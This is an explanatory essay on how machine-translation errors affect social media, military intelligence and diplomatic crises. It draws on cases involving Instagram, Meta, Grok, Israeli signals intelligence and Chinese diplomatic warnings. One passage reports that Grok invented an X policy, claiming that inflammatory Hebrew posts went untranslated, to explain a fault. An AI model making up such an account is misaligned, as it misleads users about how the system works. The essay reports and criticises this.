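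In October 2023, during the first weeks of the war in Gaza, Instagram's "see translation" feature inserted the word "terrorist" into the English translations of some users' profiles. These profiles contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic phrase *alhamdulillah*, "praise be to God". One was translated as "Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom", according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*.

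The Arabic phrase translated correctly on its own, and the error appeared only when "Palestinian" was added. Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a research and advocacy group, suspected that the system had learned to associate the words from hostile writing online. Meta apologised and said it had fixed a problem, but six days later it had not explained the cause. By then, users' theories included a disgruntled employee and government interference. Many users already accused Meta of suppressing posts in support of Palestinians, and an unexplained insult from its software probably deepened their distrust.

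In July 2025 Meta's automatic English translation of a post wrongly said that Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, had died. The original post, written by his office in Kannada, the state's main language, said he had paid his last respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi. Siddaramaiah asked Meta to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until it was reliable. Meta apologised and said it had fixed the fault. A false report of a leader's death could cause real trouble at a tense time, but this one was easy to disprove because Siddaramaiah himself objected to it in public.

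### Grok's translations on X

X began replacing Google Translate with Grok in June 2025, Social Media Today reported. The most serious political error since then involved India and the Maldives. On 26 January 2026, India's Republic Day, Prime Minister Narendra Modi replied to greetings from the Maldivian president, Mohamed Muizzu. He wrote in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, which has only a few hundred thousand speakers. He thanked Muizzu and said he looked forward to working together.

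Grok's English version of the post changed Republic Day to Independence Day, which is in August, and added claims that the Maldivian government had taken part in "anti-India campaigns" and had been "at the forefront of the protests". NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"* printed both texts, which have almost nothing in common beyond a reference to an Indian national holiday.

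Muizzu had won office in 2023 on a promise to send Indian troops home, so a lot of online text links the two countries with anti-Indian protest. A system that could process little of the Dhivehi may have filled in words that usually appear near the countries' names, much as Nicholas suspected Instagram's system had done. X has not confirmed this.

Screenshots spread quickly. The Deccan Chronicle reported that critics worried readers would take the text for India's official position. NewsX wrote that Grok's team corrected the translation but that "the damage was done". Neither outlet specified the damage. No diplomat is known to have protested, and Maldivians, who had the most reason to take offence, could read the original.

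A missing translation can cause political trouble. In November 2025 X translated some Hebrew posts but showed a message on others that Hebrew was "not currently supported". When users asked Grok about this, it replied that X had decided not to translate posts it considered inflammatory, according to Al-Bab's *How X got into a muddle over 'inflammatory' posts in Hebrew* (2025). The explanation went viral and made people angry, but The Forward's *Grok said Hebrew translation was disabled on X — but it's not* found that it was false. Grok had made up the policy to explain a fault. The rumour seems to have started with a post advertising a pop group's new single.

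X made translation automatic for everyone in April 2026. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said the quality had improved substantially in the previous couple of months, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), but not everybody in Japan agreed. In July the novelist Yuu Kamiya, who speaks Japanese and Portuguese, complained in a post that the feature displayed things "that were never written", and about 84,000 people liked it. Unseen Japan's *Japanese Social Media Auto-Translation* describes this and other complaints. Some users saw the surname of the politician Sanae Takaichi shortened to "Takai".

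Japanese writers often leave out the subject of a sentence. A post that reads "finally did it" could be about the writer, a rival or a minister, and translation software has to pick one for the English sentence. If it picks the wrong person for an accusation, readers who don't notice that they are reading a translation will think the author accused that person.

Accurate translations can cause friction too. Kanon Aoki, a YouTuber and former television presenter, argued that automatic translation shows xenophobic posts by a small minority of Japanese users to the whole world, and leaves the impression that all Japanese people think that way. A foreign reader angered by such a post may have read an accurate translation, so a rise in online quarrels after April would not by itself be evidence of mistranslation. The feature has also done some good, as when a manga artist's story about meeting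 American soldiers in a restaurant reached about 24 million views.

### Mostly plain errors

The table sorts the cases by whether the translation got the meaning wrong, got the tone or force wrong, or gave only one reading of ambiguous wording.

| Case | Kind of failure | Source of the difficulty | Documented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mokusatsu*, 1945 | probably none | one word taken out of its sentence | the Allies correctly understood a refusal |
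| "We will bury you", 1956 | force, disputed | a figure of speech | lasting alarm in the United States |
| "Kuzma's mother" | force | an idiom | confusion |
| Arabic greeting, 2017 | wrong meaning | a shortened blessing in dialect | an arrest |
| Burmese call to kill, 2018 | wrong meaning | unknown | Facebook withdrew the feature |
| Xi Jinping, 2020 | wrong meaning | a missing name | an apology, and the feature withdrawn again |
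| Instagram profiles, 2023 | wrong meaning | probably learned associations | an apology |
| Siddaramaiah, 2025 | wrong meaning | who did what | an apology |
| Modi, 2026 | wrong meaning | probably too little Dhivehi text | an online row and a correction |

All six machine errors changed the basic meaning, but only the Arabic greeting clearly involved an idiom. A system that translated every idiom correctly could still have produced the insult to Xi. The software's worst political errors have come from names, grammar and small languages.

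Errors of tone would be missing from the list even if they were common or harmful, because they are hard to notice. An English reader can tell that "Mr Shithole" is a mistake, but has no reason to check the Russian after reading that troops "took" a town.

The same goes for ambiguity. NHK's subtitles led to the end of a service, but that dispute was over names. A closer example involves human reviewers rather than software. After the 2021 military coup in Myanmar, a Facebook user wrote a post in Burmese against the new regime, which included a swear word followed by တရုတ်, a word that can mean either China or Chinese people. Four reviewers all took it to mean the people, and Facebook removed the post as hate speech. The case is public only because the user appealed to the Oversight Board, which reversed the decision on the grounds that the rest of the post was about governments and their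 policies.

### What incident databases leave out

Several organisations collect reports of harm involving AI. These collections show that a kind of error can happen, preserve what a company said about it at the time, and make it easier to notice when problems recur. Facebook, for example, withdrew its Burmese translations twice in a year and a half.

Incident databases are less useful for confirming a story. The AI Incident Database holds 26 reports on the 2017 arrest, including The Daily Dot's *Facebook Apologizes After Translation Fail Leads to False Arrest* (2017). Much of the coverage repeats *Haaretz*, so the number of reports doesn't make it any more certain that no Arabic speaker checked the post.

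Some entries also record one side of a dispute as fact. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Google Translate Mistranslates Korean Cultural Terms, Causing Controversy* (2026) lists "Takeshima" as a mistranslation of "Dokdo", but whether a Japanese translation should use the Japanese name is part of the dispute.

The larger problem is that people can't report errors they haven't noticed. Noticing one usually takes someone who reads both languages, and it makes the news only if it involves a famous name or an outrageous result. The errors involving Xi, Modi and Siddaramaiah were newsworthy in this way, but one that makes a shopkeeper's Arabic post look slightly more hostile in Hebrew is not.

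Errors that make a threat look harmless are especially likely to go unreported. If Facebook had translated a real call to violence as "good morning", the police would have arrested nobody and *Haaretz* would have had no arrest to report. The Burmese post mistranslated as a remark about a rainbow came to light because reporters were searching for such posts.

Counting entries can't show whether harmful errors are becoming more common either. Suppose that software makes 1,000 harmful errors in each of two years (the numbers are invented). In the first year, people notice 2% of them and journalists write about a quarter of those, which gives five entries. In the second year, automatic translation puts the posts in front of more bilingual readers, who notice 8%. If journalists still write about a quarter of those, the database gains 20 entries, four times as many, although the number of errors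 hasn't changed. The count could also fall without any drop in errors, because mistakes are harder to spot as translations become more fluent.

Some errors are known only because someone happened to mention them. In a discussion on Language Log, one reader recalled that Facebook used to translate חג שמח, the usual Hebrew greeting for any holiday, as "Merry Christmas", at least from Hanukkah until Passover. The reader said users complained to each other because they could find no effective way to complain to Facebook.

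## What can go wrong when intelligence services and armed forces rely on it?

The Israeli police who arrested a man over a morning greeting in 2017 had the whole post, but intelligence officers often have less to read. Before an intercepted phone call affects a decision, software may have transcribed it, translated it, picked it out from thousands of others and summarized it, and the officer may read only the summary. Armed forces rarely publish their mistakes, so most of the evidence comes from anonymous officers who talked to journalists.

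### From a phone call to a commander

In a hypothetical phone call in Lebanese Arabic, a grandmother greets her grandson with *to'oborni*, literally "may you bury me", an endearment expressing the hope that he will outlive her. He laughs and tells her that his football team slaughtered the next village and will flatten another on Friday.

Speech recognition software first turns the recording into text, leaving out laughter that a listener would hear. It also works poorly with some accents. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites a study of spoken English in which software did 2 to 12 percentage points worse on other accents than on General American. The institute also reports that recognition of Mandarin tones fell from about 95% when they were spoken separately to 80% in continuous speech.

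Speech recognition software can also add words that nobody said. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that OpenAI has admitted that Whisper, its model for transcribing and translating speech, makes up text. The invented text has included violent rhetoric. The Israeli military used OpenAI models heavily after October 2023, but the data the reporters saw did not show which ones, so there is no evidence that Whisper transcribed calls from Gaza.

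The translation may keep the literal reference to burial but lose the affection it expresses. Anyone who reads Arabic could spot this in the transcript, but someone who reads only the Hebrew or English translation could not. Translation can also erase distinctions the speaker made. Arabic has different words for a plane landing and a landing from boats, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute points out, while English uses "landing" for both. An analyst who reads "the landing is at six" can't tell from that sentence which kind is meant.

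Next, a filter selects which messages a person will see. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* explains that Israel collects far too much raw data for people to sort by hand. One Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that he used Microsoft's cloud service to find people giving each other directions, which the military's own systems could use to pinpoint locations. A filter that works on translated text can't find anything the translation has lost, but it will find a call whose translation mentions burying, slaughtering and flattening.

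A summary of that call might read "Speaker boasts of killings in a nearby village and announces an attack for Friday." It would omit the football because summaries leave out details that seem minor. An analyst who opened the full translation would probably see a goalkeeper or a score and realise that the speaker was discussing a match. *When AI Doesn't Speak Arabic* (Frank, 2026) describes a related problem with AI summaries of Arabic media. When a model finds too little material in Arabic, it may fill the gap from English sources without flagging this to the analyst.

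The analyst can still check the recording or the transcript, but Mednick and colleagues report that this takes an extra step. Many people won't take it. Defense One (2026) reported that researchers at the Wharton business school found that language model users spent less and less time checking answers, and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, suggested another motive in the Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, a longer version of the Associated Press story. Mimran said that some people are lazy, but others "might be afraid to go against the machine" in case they turn out to be wrong.

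Commanders are the least able to notice a mistranslation. In a *Washington Post* investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, former Israeli officials said that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from software or from a person. "Everything was treated as the same," one of them said. Analysts could click through to the evidence behind a prediction, but a commander who doesn't know that a machine translated a call has no reason to ask for a linguist.

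### A thousand false alarms

Even very accurate software produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. In an invented example, suppose a service collects 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are real threats. Its software flags 99 of those, but translation makes 0.1% of the harmless messages look threatening. The table rounds the numbers slightly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
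| Real threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,099 | 998,901 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,099 flagged messages, only 99 (9%) are real threats, even though the software classifies 99.9% of all messages correctly. This happens because harmless messages outnumber threats by about 10,000 to one. If better translation cut the error rate to 0.01%, there would be 100 false alarms, and about half of the flags would be real. For nine flags in ten to be real, the software could raise only 11 false alarms, or one in about 91,000 harmless messages.

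False alarms won't fall evenly across speakers. If the software mistakes the endearment "may you bury me" for a threat, it will probably do so every time someone says it, so speakers of one dialect could account for most of the flags.

False alarms can also build up against one person. Somebody who sends 50 harmless messages a day sends 18,250 in a year, and if mistranslation makes 0.1% of them look threatening, that person will be flagged about 18 times. A reviewer may treat the 18 flags as separate pieces of evidence, although they could all come from the same mistranslated phrase. An officer who used Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, told the Associated Press that it takes intercepted phone calls into account. The officer did not say whether mistranslated calls had raised anyone's score.

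A system can still be very useful even if only 9% of its flags are real. If a linguist needs five minutes to check a flagged message against the original, 1,099 flags take about 92 hours, or one working day for 13 people. Skimming all million messages at 30 seconds each would take about 1,190 people a working day. The service gains a lot if it treats a flag as a reason to call a linguist, but it will be wrong about ten times out of eleven if it treats the flag as a finding.

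### Threats that nobody flags

Translation can also make a threat look harmless. In Russian, "to let loose the red rooster" (пустить красного петуха) means to set fire to a building. "Tonight we let the red rooster loose at the depot" is a plan for arson, but a literal translation appears to be about a bird, so a filter for violent content will miss it.

Suppose that 20 of the 99 threats in the example depend on idioms like this one, and that the software translates them all literally. The service then misses 21 of the 100 threats, which are among almost 999,000 messages that nobody reads. If staff check 1,000 of those messages at random, they have about a 2% chance of finding even one of the threats. Like the Burmese call to kill that Facebook translated as a remark about a rainbow, these threats will probably stay hidden unless somebody looks for them.

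Code words are harder still, because a translation can be accurate and still miss what the speaker means. A person familiar with the Israeli systems told *The Washington Post* that Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, "watermelon", to mean a bomb. The software could not tell their conversations from those about fruit. Flagging every use of the word would bring back the false alarms, and the person questioned whether they would want to hear about every mention of watermelon when there were a thousand conversations a day.

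A linguist who had followed the same speakers for months might notice that a man with no connection to the fruit trade was arranging a delivery of watermelons in January. To notice this, the linguist has to know about the man as well as understand Arabic. Software would need at least a record of his earlier calls.

### Too many messages, too few linguists

Without machine translation, most intercepted messages would go untranslated. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that in 2016 fewer than 500 people across the British armed forces had professional working proficiency in a foreign language. That is less than half of the 1,190 needed for the hypothetical million messages, and they were divided among all the languages Britain might need.

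The United States is short of linguists too. Its guidelines call for at least 80% of special operations forces to have a minimum ability in a foreign language. By 2023, only three of the eight active-duty Army special operations formations had reached that target.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute blames both governments for the shortage. Britain made foreign languages optional in the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at 16, and later cut money for military language courses. American forces also waste some of their linguists. One Arabic linguist recalled serving in Iraq on a team in which half the members were specialists in Korean.

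Hiring local interpreters is an alternative, but the work is dangerous for them, and their family ties can make security vetting difficult. They can also distort what they translate, as some did in Vietnam to avoid upsetting their American employers. People now worry about similar softening by chat models.

The institute's article concedes that machines translate more text, faster and at lower cost. It argues that their quality is worse, but some of its evidence is weak. It cites a 34% failure rate "in maintaining context across multilingual translations", which it credits to the "Massachusetts Institute of Technology Review", without naming the models or languages or explaining what counted as a failure. A verdict that machine translation was "fatally flawed" in the Bosnian War describes software from the 1990s. The article also claims that Uzbek has no military terminology, which is hard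 to believe because Uzbekistan has an army.

Swahili has about 200 million speakers and the US Defense Department calls it a strategic language, but there is still too little Swahili text to train good translation systems. Correcting a machine translation can take as many as three changes per sentence, so in a fast-moving campaign officers may have to choose between using an unchecked translation and waiting for a checked one that arrives too late.

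The article also describes an Israeli interrogator who came to believe a suspect because of an Arabic hand gesture. This is a good reason to have a linguist in the interrogation room, but a linguist who only hears the audio would miss the gesture, just as an AI system would.

### What happened in Israel

Israel went further than most countries in replacing linguists with software, and has since partly reversed the change. Before the war in Gaza, The National Interest's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* called the new automatic translation "highly accurate". Daily Alert's summary of the argument was that translation from Arabic and Persian into Hebrew gave analysts "direct contact with raw material". But the analysts were reading the software's translations, so their understanding of the material depended on how good those translations were.

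Yossi Sariel, who took command of the signals intelligence agency Unit 8200 in 2021, had written a book predicting that technology could, within five years, replace 80% of intelligence analysts who specialised in foreign languages. Under Sariel and other leaders, the unit cut its Arabic specialists, according to the *Washington Post* investigation. By October 2023, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice as many as ten years earlier. Former military leaders also described an internal audit that found some Arabic-processing systems failed to interpret important slang.

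Two former senior commanders told the newspaper that the focus on AI was a significant reason Hamas's attack on 7 October surprised Israel. Their example, which did not involve a language failure, was an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

After the attack, the military chose targets much faster. Mimran said that approving a single airstrike used to take up to 20 people at least a day, and that with AI the military was approving hundreds a week. The military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but cut this to one at the start of the war. In some cases soldiers attacked with none. They were therefore less likely to find evidence that contradicted a mistranslated call.

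The military's rules require an Arabic-speaking officer to review any translated phone call used to identify a target. But an intelligence officer told the Associated Press that he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. This is the most direct public testimony that machine translation has affected the use of force, but it comes from one anonymous person, who did not identify the mistakes or say whether anyone died because of them.

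Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gave a more specific example in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. She said software had mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload" and added people to a target list, but somebody caught the error. Khlaaf was retelling the Associated Press's findings in an interview, so the details are less certain than the officer's own statement.

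The Israeli military says its AI tools make intelligence more accurate and have often reduced civilian casualties. Outsiders can rarely check this for a particular strike. In November 2023, an Israeli airstrike in southern Lebanon hit a car and killed three girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer thought that AI had probably picked out a house, and that the error could have happened at any point before or after that. The military denied that AI was used during the strike itself, but would not say whether it had helped select the target. Nobody has linked this strike to a translation, but the same uncertainty would surround a strike that did start with a misunderstood phone call.

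In 2025 the lieutenant colonel who heads the military's intelligence language school, identified only as H, said the war had clearly shown that technology could not replace people in language work. The head of a language school has an interest in that conclusion, but the military was acting on it by planning to recruit more people for this work, according to Ynetnews' *'Machines can't replace people'*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes H's remark directly, while Ynetnews gives it in reported speech.

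The school's courses cover much of what the audit found missing. Students learn Syrian, Lebanese, Iraqi, Palestinian and Bedouin Arabic, and recently also the Arabic of Yemen, where the Houthis are based. They study slang, songs and social media posts, and sometimes a conversation the military has just intercepted. One Persian teacher told Ynetnews that a dictionary won't help students much if they don't learn the language's expressions on the course.

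Much less is publicly known about American tools. Frank writes that US defence analysts now receive machine-translated Arabic intercepts and warns that the software loses idioms, but does not describe any intercept that the analysts misread. Frank's example, "the dogs bark but the caravan moves on", is also an easy one, because a reader who has never heard it can probably guess from a literal translation that the caravan is ignoring its critics.

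### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The error came from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

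Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship, according to the passages of CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said military planes were already in the air. Officials called off the operation just before it began, after looking more closely at the report. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a judgement about how China would have reacted, which nobody can check.

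The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

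None of these accounts mentions translation, so the case is not evidence about mistranslation. The manifest or the intercepted signals may have been in Chinese or Persian, but no source has said so, and the chatbot could have made the same mistake with documents in English.

The case shows how a machine's error can gain authority. Officers trust the standard format partly because they expect someone to have checked the contents, but here the software produced both the format and the mistake. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) adds that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and have no single standard for verifying their output. A neatly typed English transcript can mislead in a similar way, because it looks the same whether a linguist or a program translated it.

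The officials stopped the boarding by going back to the intelligence behind the report. If that intelligence is a phone call in Yemeni Arabic, they need someone who understands the dialect to check it before the planes take off.

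## Could a mistranslation make a crisis between states worse?

Unlike people on an intercepted phone call, governments issuing a diplomatic warning intend an adversary to read their words. *China fires verbal warning shot at US over Taiwan* (Noury, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in May 2026 that any misstep over Taiwan could push China and the United States towards direct confrontation. A translation with "will push" instead of "could push" would have made the warning harsher.

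A mistranslation could make a crisis worse by misrepresenting how serious a government is. Governments show this by choosing among stock phrases of different strengths. If a translation is one grade too strong, the other side may take a complaint for a threat of war and put its forces on alert. If it is one grade too weak, the other side may carry on with something it would otherwise have stopped. The first government will then respond to that reaction, and in a fast crisis nobody may have time to find the translation error that caused it.

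American officials have a scale of warnings about the use of force. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, describes how Washington can start with statements that don't mention force, then say that "no option has been taken off the table", then that "all options are on the table", and then that "the military option is on the table". The first two quoted phrases have the same literal meaning, so a translator who works only from the meaning could give both the same wording in Chinese and erase the step between them.

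### "Do not say you were not warned"

One of China's best-known warnings is the classical Chinese phrase 勿谓言之不预, literally "do not say that it was not said in advance". Goldkorn (2022), in *Editor's Note for Monday, August 22, 2022*, traces it to the Qing dynasty, when the Qianlong Emperor used it in a letter to King George rejecting British requests for trade.

Godwin and Miller place it seventh of nine warnings, ordered roughly from mildest to strongest. China used most of these warnings against Vietnam in 1978 and 1979, in a border dispute that was also about Vietnam's ambitions in Cambodia.

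| | Warning | Use against Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The other side is "playing with fire" and may "get burned" | – |
| 2 | China has shown restraint, which is not weakness | 7 November 1978, Foreign Ministry protest |
| 3 | Do "not turn a deaf ear to China's warnings" | 10 November, *People's Daily* editorial |
| 4 | "How far will you go? We shall wait and see" | the same editorial |
| 5 | "China's forbearance has limits" | 13 December, Foreign Ministry protest |
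| 6 | The other side "will meet the punishment it deserves" | 25 December, *People's Daily* editorial |
| 7 | "Do not complain later that we did not give you clear warning in advance" | the same editorial |
| 8 | China is "forced to counterattack" | 17 February 1979, government statement |
| 9 | "If we are attacked, we will certainly counterattack" | 25 December, the same editorial |

Chinese troops attacked on 17 February, 54 days after the December editorial. Godwin and Miller later inferred from public statements that Beijing had already decided to use force when the editorial appeared.

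The rank of whoever issues a warning also matters. A government statement outranks one from the Foreign Ministry, which outranks a spokesman's remark. In *People's Daily*, an editorial outranks a "commentator article", but both represent the views of the newspaper and, through it, the Communist Party's Central Committee. An English reader could easily mistake a commentator article for one columnist's opinion, and someone who pastes only the text into a translation app won't see the label.

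The phrase also ended a *People's Daily* editorial aimed at India on 22 September 1962, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. China attacked four weeks later. The phrase has a fearsome reputation because it preceded two wars. When *People's Daily* used it towards Taiwan in October 2020, Jo described it in *If War Breaks Out, It's All Because of 'Independence'* as the highest level of diplomatic language. Jo also wrote in the headline that it had appeared one day before the war with India, which doesn't fit the September date.

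No war followed in 2020, or in 2017, when Chinese media republished the 1962 warnings during a border standoff with India, or in 2022, when Beijing used the phrase about a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. Goldkorn notes several other recent uses against the United States and Taiwan. A reader who takes the phrase as an announcement of war will now be wrong more often than right.

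The phrase's history is hard to follow in English because translators word it differently. Goldkorn gives it as "Don't say that I didn't warn you". Firstpost, an Indian news site, quotes one of the republished editorials as saying "don't blame us that we didn't warn you", apparently the same phrase. Jo's headline uses "Do Not Say You Were Not Informed in Advance", which could pass for a routine administrative notice. An analyst who searched English translations for one of these versions would miss the others, and might not realise that Beijing was repeating words it had used before two wars.

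Published tests of translation software don't seem to include Beijing's warning "don't say I didn't warn you." A current language model would probably translate the words correctly, since they are so close to an English saying. But English speakers use that saying about things as minor as a spicy curry, so an accurate translation may give no hint of where the phrase ranks among Beijing's warnings.

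### When the official translation changes the grade

Relying on official English versions does not always avoid the problem. Godwin and Miller treat leaders' statements as authoritative when China's own foreign-language outlets publish them, because officials have vetted the translation. But Bell (2022), in *'Translators and traitors'*, an analysis for the University of Technology Sydney, finds that the Foreign Ministry's translations can be weaker or stronger than the Chinese. Some are poor, and professional translators in China compare the ministry's work to a cart built behind closed doors, whose wheels may not fit the road. Bell thinks other differences are probably deliberate, because the Chinese text is for people at home and the English one is for foreigners.

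In July 2022, shortly before Pelosi's visit, Xi warned President Biden about Taiwan with the idiom 玩火自焚. The official English translation was "Those who play with fire will perish by it". Bell says that "will get burned" would have been enough. "Playing with fire" is the mildest warning on Godwin and Miller's list, but the translation made it read something like a death threat. Bell suggests that Beijing wanted to sound severe abroad without leading people at home to expect stronger retaliation than it would deliver. Even a mild phrase carried a lot of weight, though, because it came from the head of state.

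The ministry toned down another statement two weeks later. A spokesman accused the United States of having "wantonly launched" wars in the Middle East, and the official English version left out "wantonly".

Foreign journalists and commentators can also go wrong by translating idioms literally. In a 2021 speech, Xi said that anyone who tried to bully China would end up 头破血流 (literally "head broken and blood flowing") against a great wall of steel. *The Washington Post* put "Heads bashed bloody" in its headline. A journalist at Xinhua, the state news agency, objected that Chinese speakers take the idiom to mean only total failure. A *Post* reporter replied that Xi could have picked a less violent idiom.

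Bell thinks both have a point and suggests giving the figurative meaning alongside the literal one. Bell also prefers "smash" to "bashed". In the Chinese sentence, the foreigners run into the wall and hurt themselves, whereas "bashed" suggests China does the hitting.

That difference could matter more in an actual crisis. Before Pelosi's visit, a spokesman said China was 严阵以待. The phrase figuratively means "fully prepared for any eventuality", but it literally describes lining up troops to await an enemy. Bell worries that readers given only the literal version could have expected the Chinese army to meet Pelosi's plane. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, printed both meanings.

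Translation can also hide a government's change of position. In early February 2022, before Russia invaded Ukraine, Beijing and Moscow declared a friendship with "no limits". Chinese officials had been using three terms, meaning "no boundaries", "no forbidden areas" and "no upper limit". By 30 March, a Foreign Ministry spokesman was using only "no upper limit", which describes how far cooperation might grow more than what it could include. An English reader who saw "no limits" each time would miss the retreat. Other signs of it did survive translation. For example, the Chinese ambassador in Washington said the cooperation had a "bottom line" in international law.

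Bell chose these examples, but such differences seem to be common. Sabine Mokry of Leiden University studied the translated foreign-policy documents that China released from 2013 to 2019. In almost half, the translation differed from the original in ways that could change a reader's view of China's intentions, according to *The Economist*, as quoted in a comment on Language Log's *Diplo speak*.

Sometimes even native speakers can't agree on how strong a phrase is. In January 2025 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, ended his first call with the new US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, by saying he hoped Rubio would 好自为之. The official translation was "act accordingly". The Associated Press said teachers and bosses use the phrase to tell somebody to behave. The linguist Victor Mair showed it to a dozen highly educated bilingual speakers. None of their translations came close to the official one,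 and they ranged from "I hope that you take good care of yourself" to "I hope that you behave yourself".

One Chinese blogger argued that diplomats should use the phrase only if their countries were about to break off relations or go to war, while a Chinese lecturer thought it far milder than a formal protest. When Mair posted a lightly edited Google Translate version of the blogger's text, the phrase came out as "be careful of yourself", which could be a threat or kind advice.

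*The Economist* thought the vagueness was useful because it let Beijing look strong at home without alienating the Trump administration. A translation deliberately made one grade weaker than the original can keep a dispute from escalating.

### What software does to diplomatic wording

The most direct recent test is a small study, *AI Translation in the Diplomatic Field*, in which Habtoor, Fallata and Alowedi had Google's Gemini translate two draft UN resolutions from English into Arabic, one on the Golan Heights and one on decolonisation. They told it to consider political and diplomatic terminology, then compared its translations with the UN's official Arabic versions.

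Gemini generally got the meaning right but sometimes changed the strength of the wording. It reduced "grave concern" about the stalled peace process to "concern". Where the resolution "calls upon Israel", it used a softer verb than the official Arabic. It also turned a request to a committee into a decision.

Some of the researchers' objections are debatable. They fault Gemini for writing that certain measures "claim" to alter something, since the official Arabic says they aim to. But the English is "purport to alter", which is closer to "claim" than to "aim". They also don't count the errors in either document, so the study can't show how often Gemini weakens a text.

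Other studies of diplomatic text rely partly on automatic scores, which are badly suited to the problem. Ranuntu and Qarimah say in *Can AI Speak Diplomacy?* that such studies are very rare. They compared Google Translate, DeepL and ChatGPT on excerpts from a Thai government address and a Trump inaugural speech. One of their measures was translation edit rate, the number of word changes needed to match a reference translation, divided by the reference's length.

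Jiang and Zhang (2024), in *Can ChatGPT Rival Neural Machine Translation?*, used four automatic measures to compare ChatGPT with translation engines on Chinese diplomatic texts. An average score of that kind can't show whether the system kept the strength of a warning. Edit rate, for example, is the number of changes a translation needs divided by the number of words in the correct version. If the correct version is "Expressing grave concern about the stalling of the peace process", which has ten words, leaving out "grave" gives an edit rate of 10%. Writing "over" instead of "about" gives the same rate, though no diplomat would notice the difference. In a 1,000-word resolution, losing "grave" would change the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

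*Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese* (2026) cites findings that GPT-4, an older model, was about as good as a junior translator but well behind experienced ones, especially in specialised fields. Newer models are better, but diplomacy is a specialised field, and foreign ministries normally have more experienced translators handle ultimatums.

### How likely is escalation?

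The claim that there is no time to consult a linguist is the weakest part of the argument, at least for planned wars. China gave India its clearest warning four weeks before it attacked, and gave Vietnam its clearest warning nearly eight weeks before. Any foreign ministry could have found a linguist in that time.

Governments also have evidence beyond words. China had cut off aid to Vietnam in July 1978, and Godwin and Miller note that its military preparations before a war are often visible. Three months before China's 1962 attack on India, a senior Chinese official told an Indian diplomat in person that China would take military action if Indian troops kept advancing, according to declassified Chinese documents described by The Hindu. India did not heed the warning. There is no sign that language was the problem, so India probably understood the threat and didn't believe it. In 1999, China's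 warnings over Taiwan reached the top of the scale, but no war followed. A perfect translation would not have shown whether Beijing meant its warnings in either case.

An Australian case shows how a second channel of communication can limit the harm from a mistranslation. In July 2022 the Chinese foreign minister gave his Australian counterpart, Penny Wong, four points for repairing relations. Each contained the words 要坚持, translated as "stick to" in the official English version. The phrase can be as strong as "must unswervingly remain committed to". Australian media reported four demands, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told a reporter that Australia "doesn't respond to demands". He also said he would trust the account of Wong, who had been in the room, over reports in Chinese media. Wong called the talks a first step towards stabilising relations. Bell judges the episode largely inconsequential.

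Having several analysts read a foreign warning helps protect a government from misjudging it only if they don't all rely on the same translation. Suppose three analysts each have a 10% chance of misjudging a warning (the numbers are invented). If they work independently from the original, the chance that all three get it wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If they all read the same machine translation, an error in it may well mislead all three, and the chance is closer to one in ten. Newspaper reports may not be an independent check either, because they could rely on the same translation.

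The argument is more convincing for a sudden incident between forces already close to each other, when officials have hours instead of weeks. China and the United States have communicated poorly in such moments. Godwin and Miller write that the two presidents had a hotline when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, but nobody used it. The two defence ministries set up another in 2008. To use it, one side must propose a time and topic and wait for the other to agree, and China closed the line twice within two years over American arms sales to Taiwan. When private channels are shut, officials have to rely more on public statements, and therefore on translations of them.

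No war is known to have begun because of a machine mistranslation. A translation that misstates the strength of a diplomatic phrase is more likely to worsen a crisis that already has other causes, and even that is hard to demonstrate. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving officials the same crisis file, with either "concern" or "grave concern" in the translated note, and asking what they would advise. Researchers could then show some of the officials the original note, with a linguist's comment, to test whether a correction undoes the effect.

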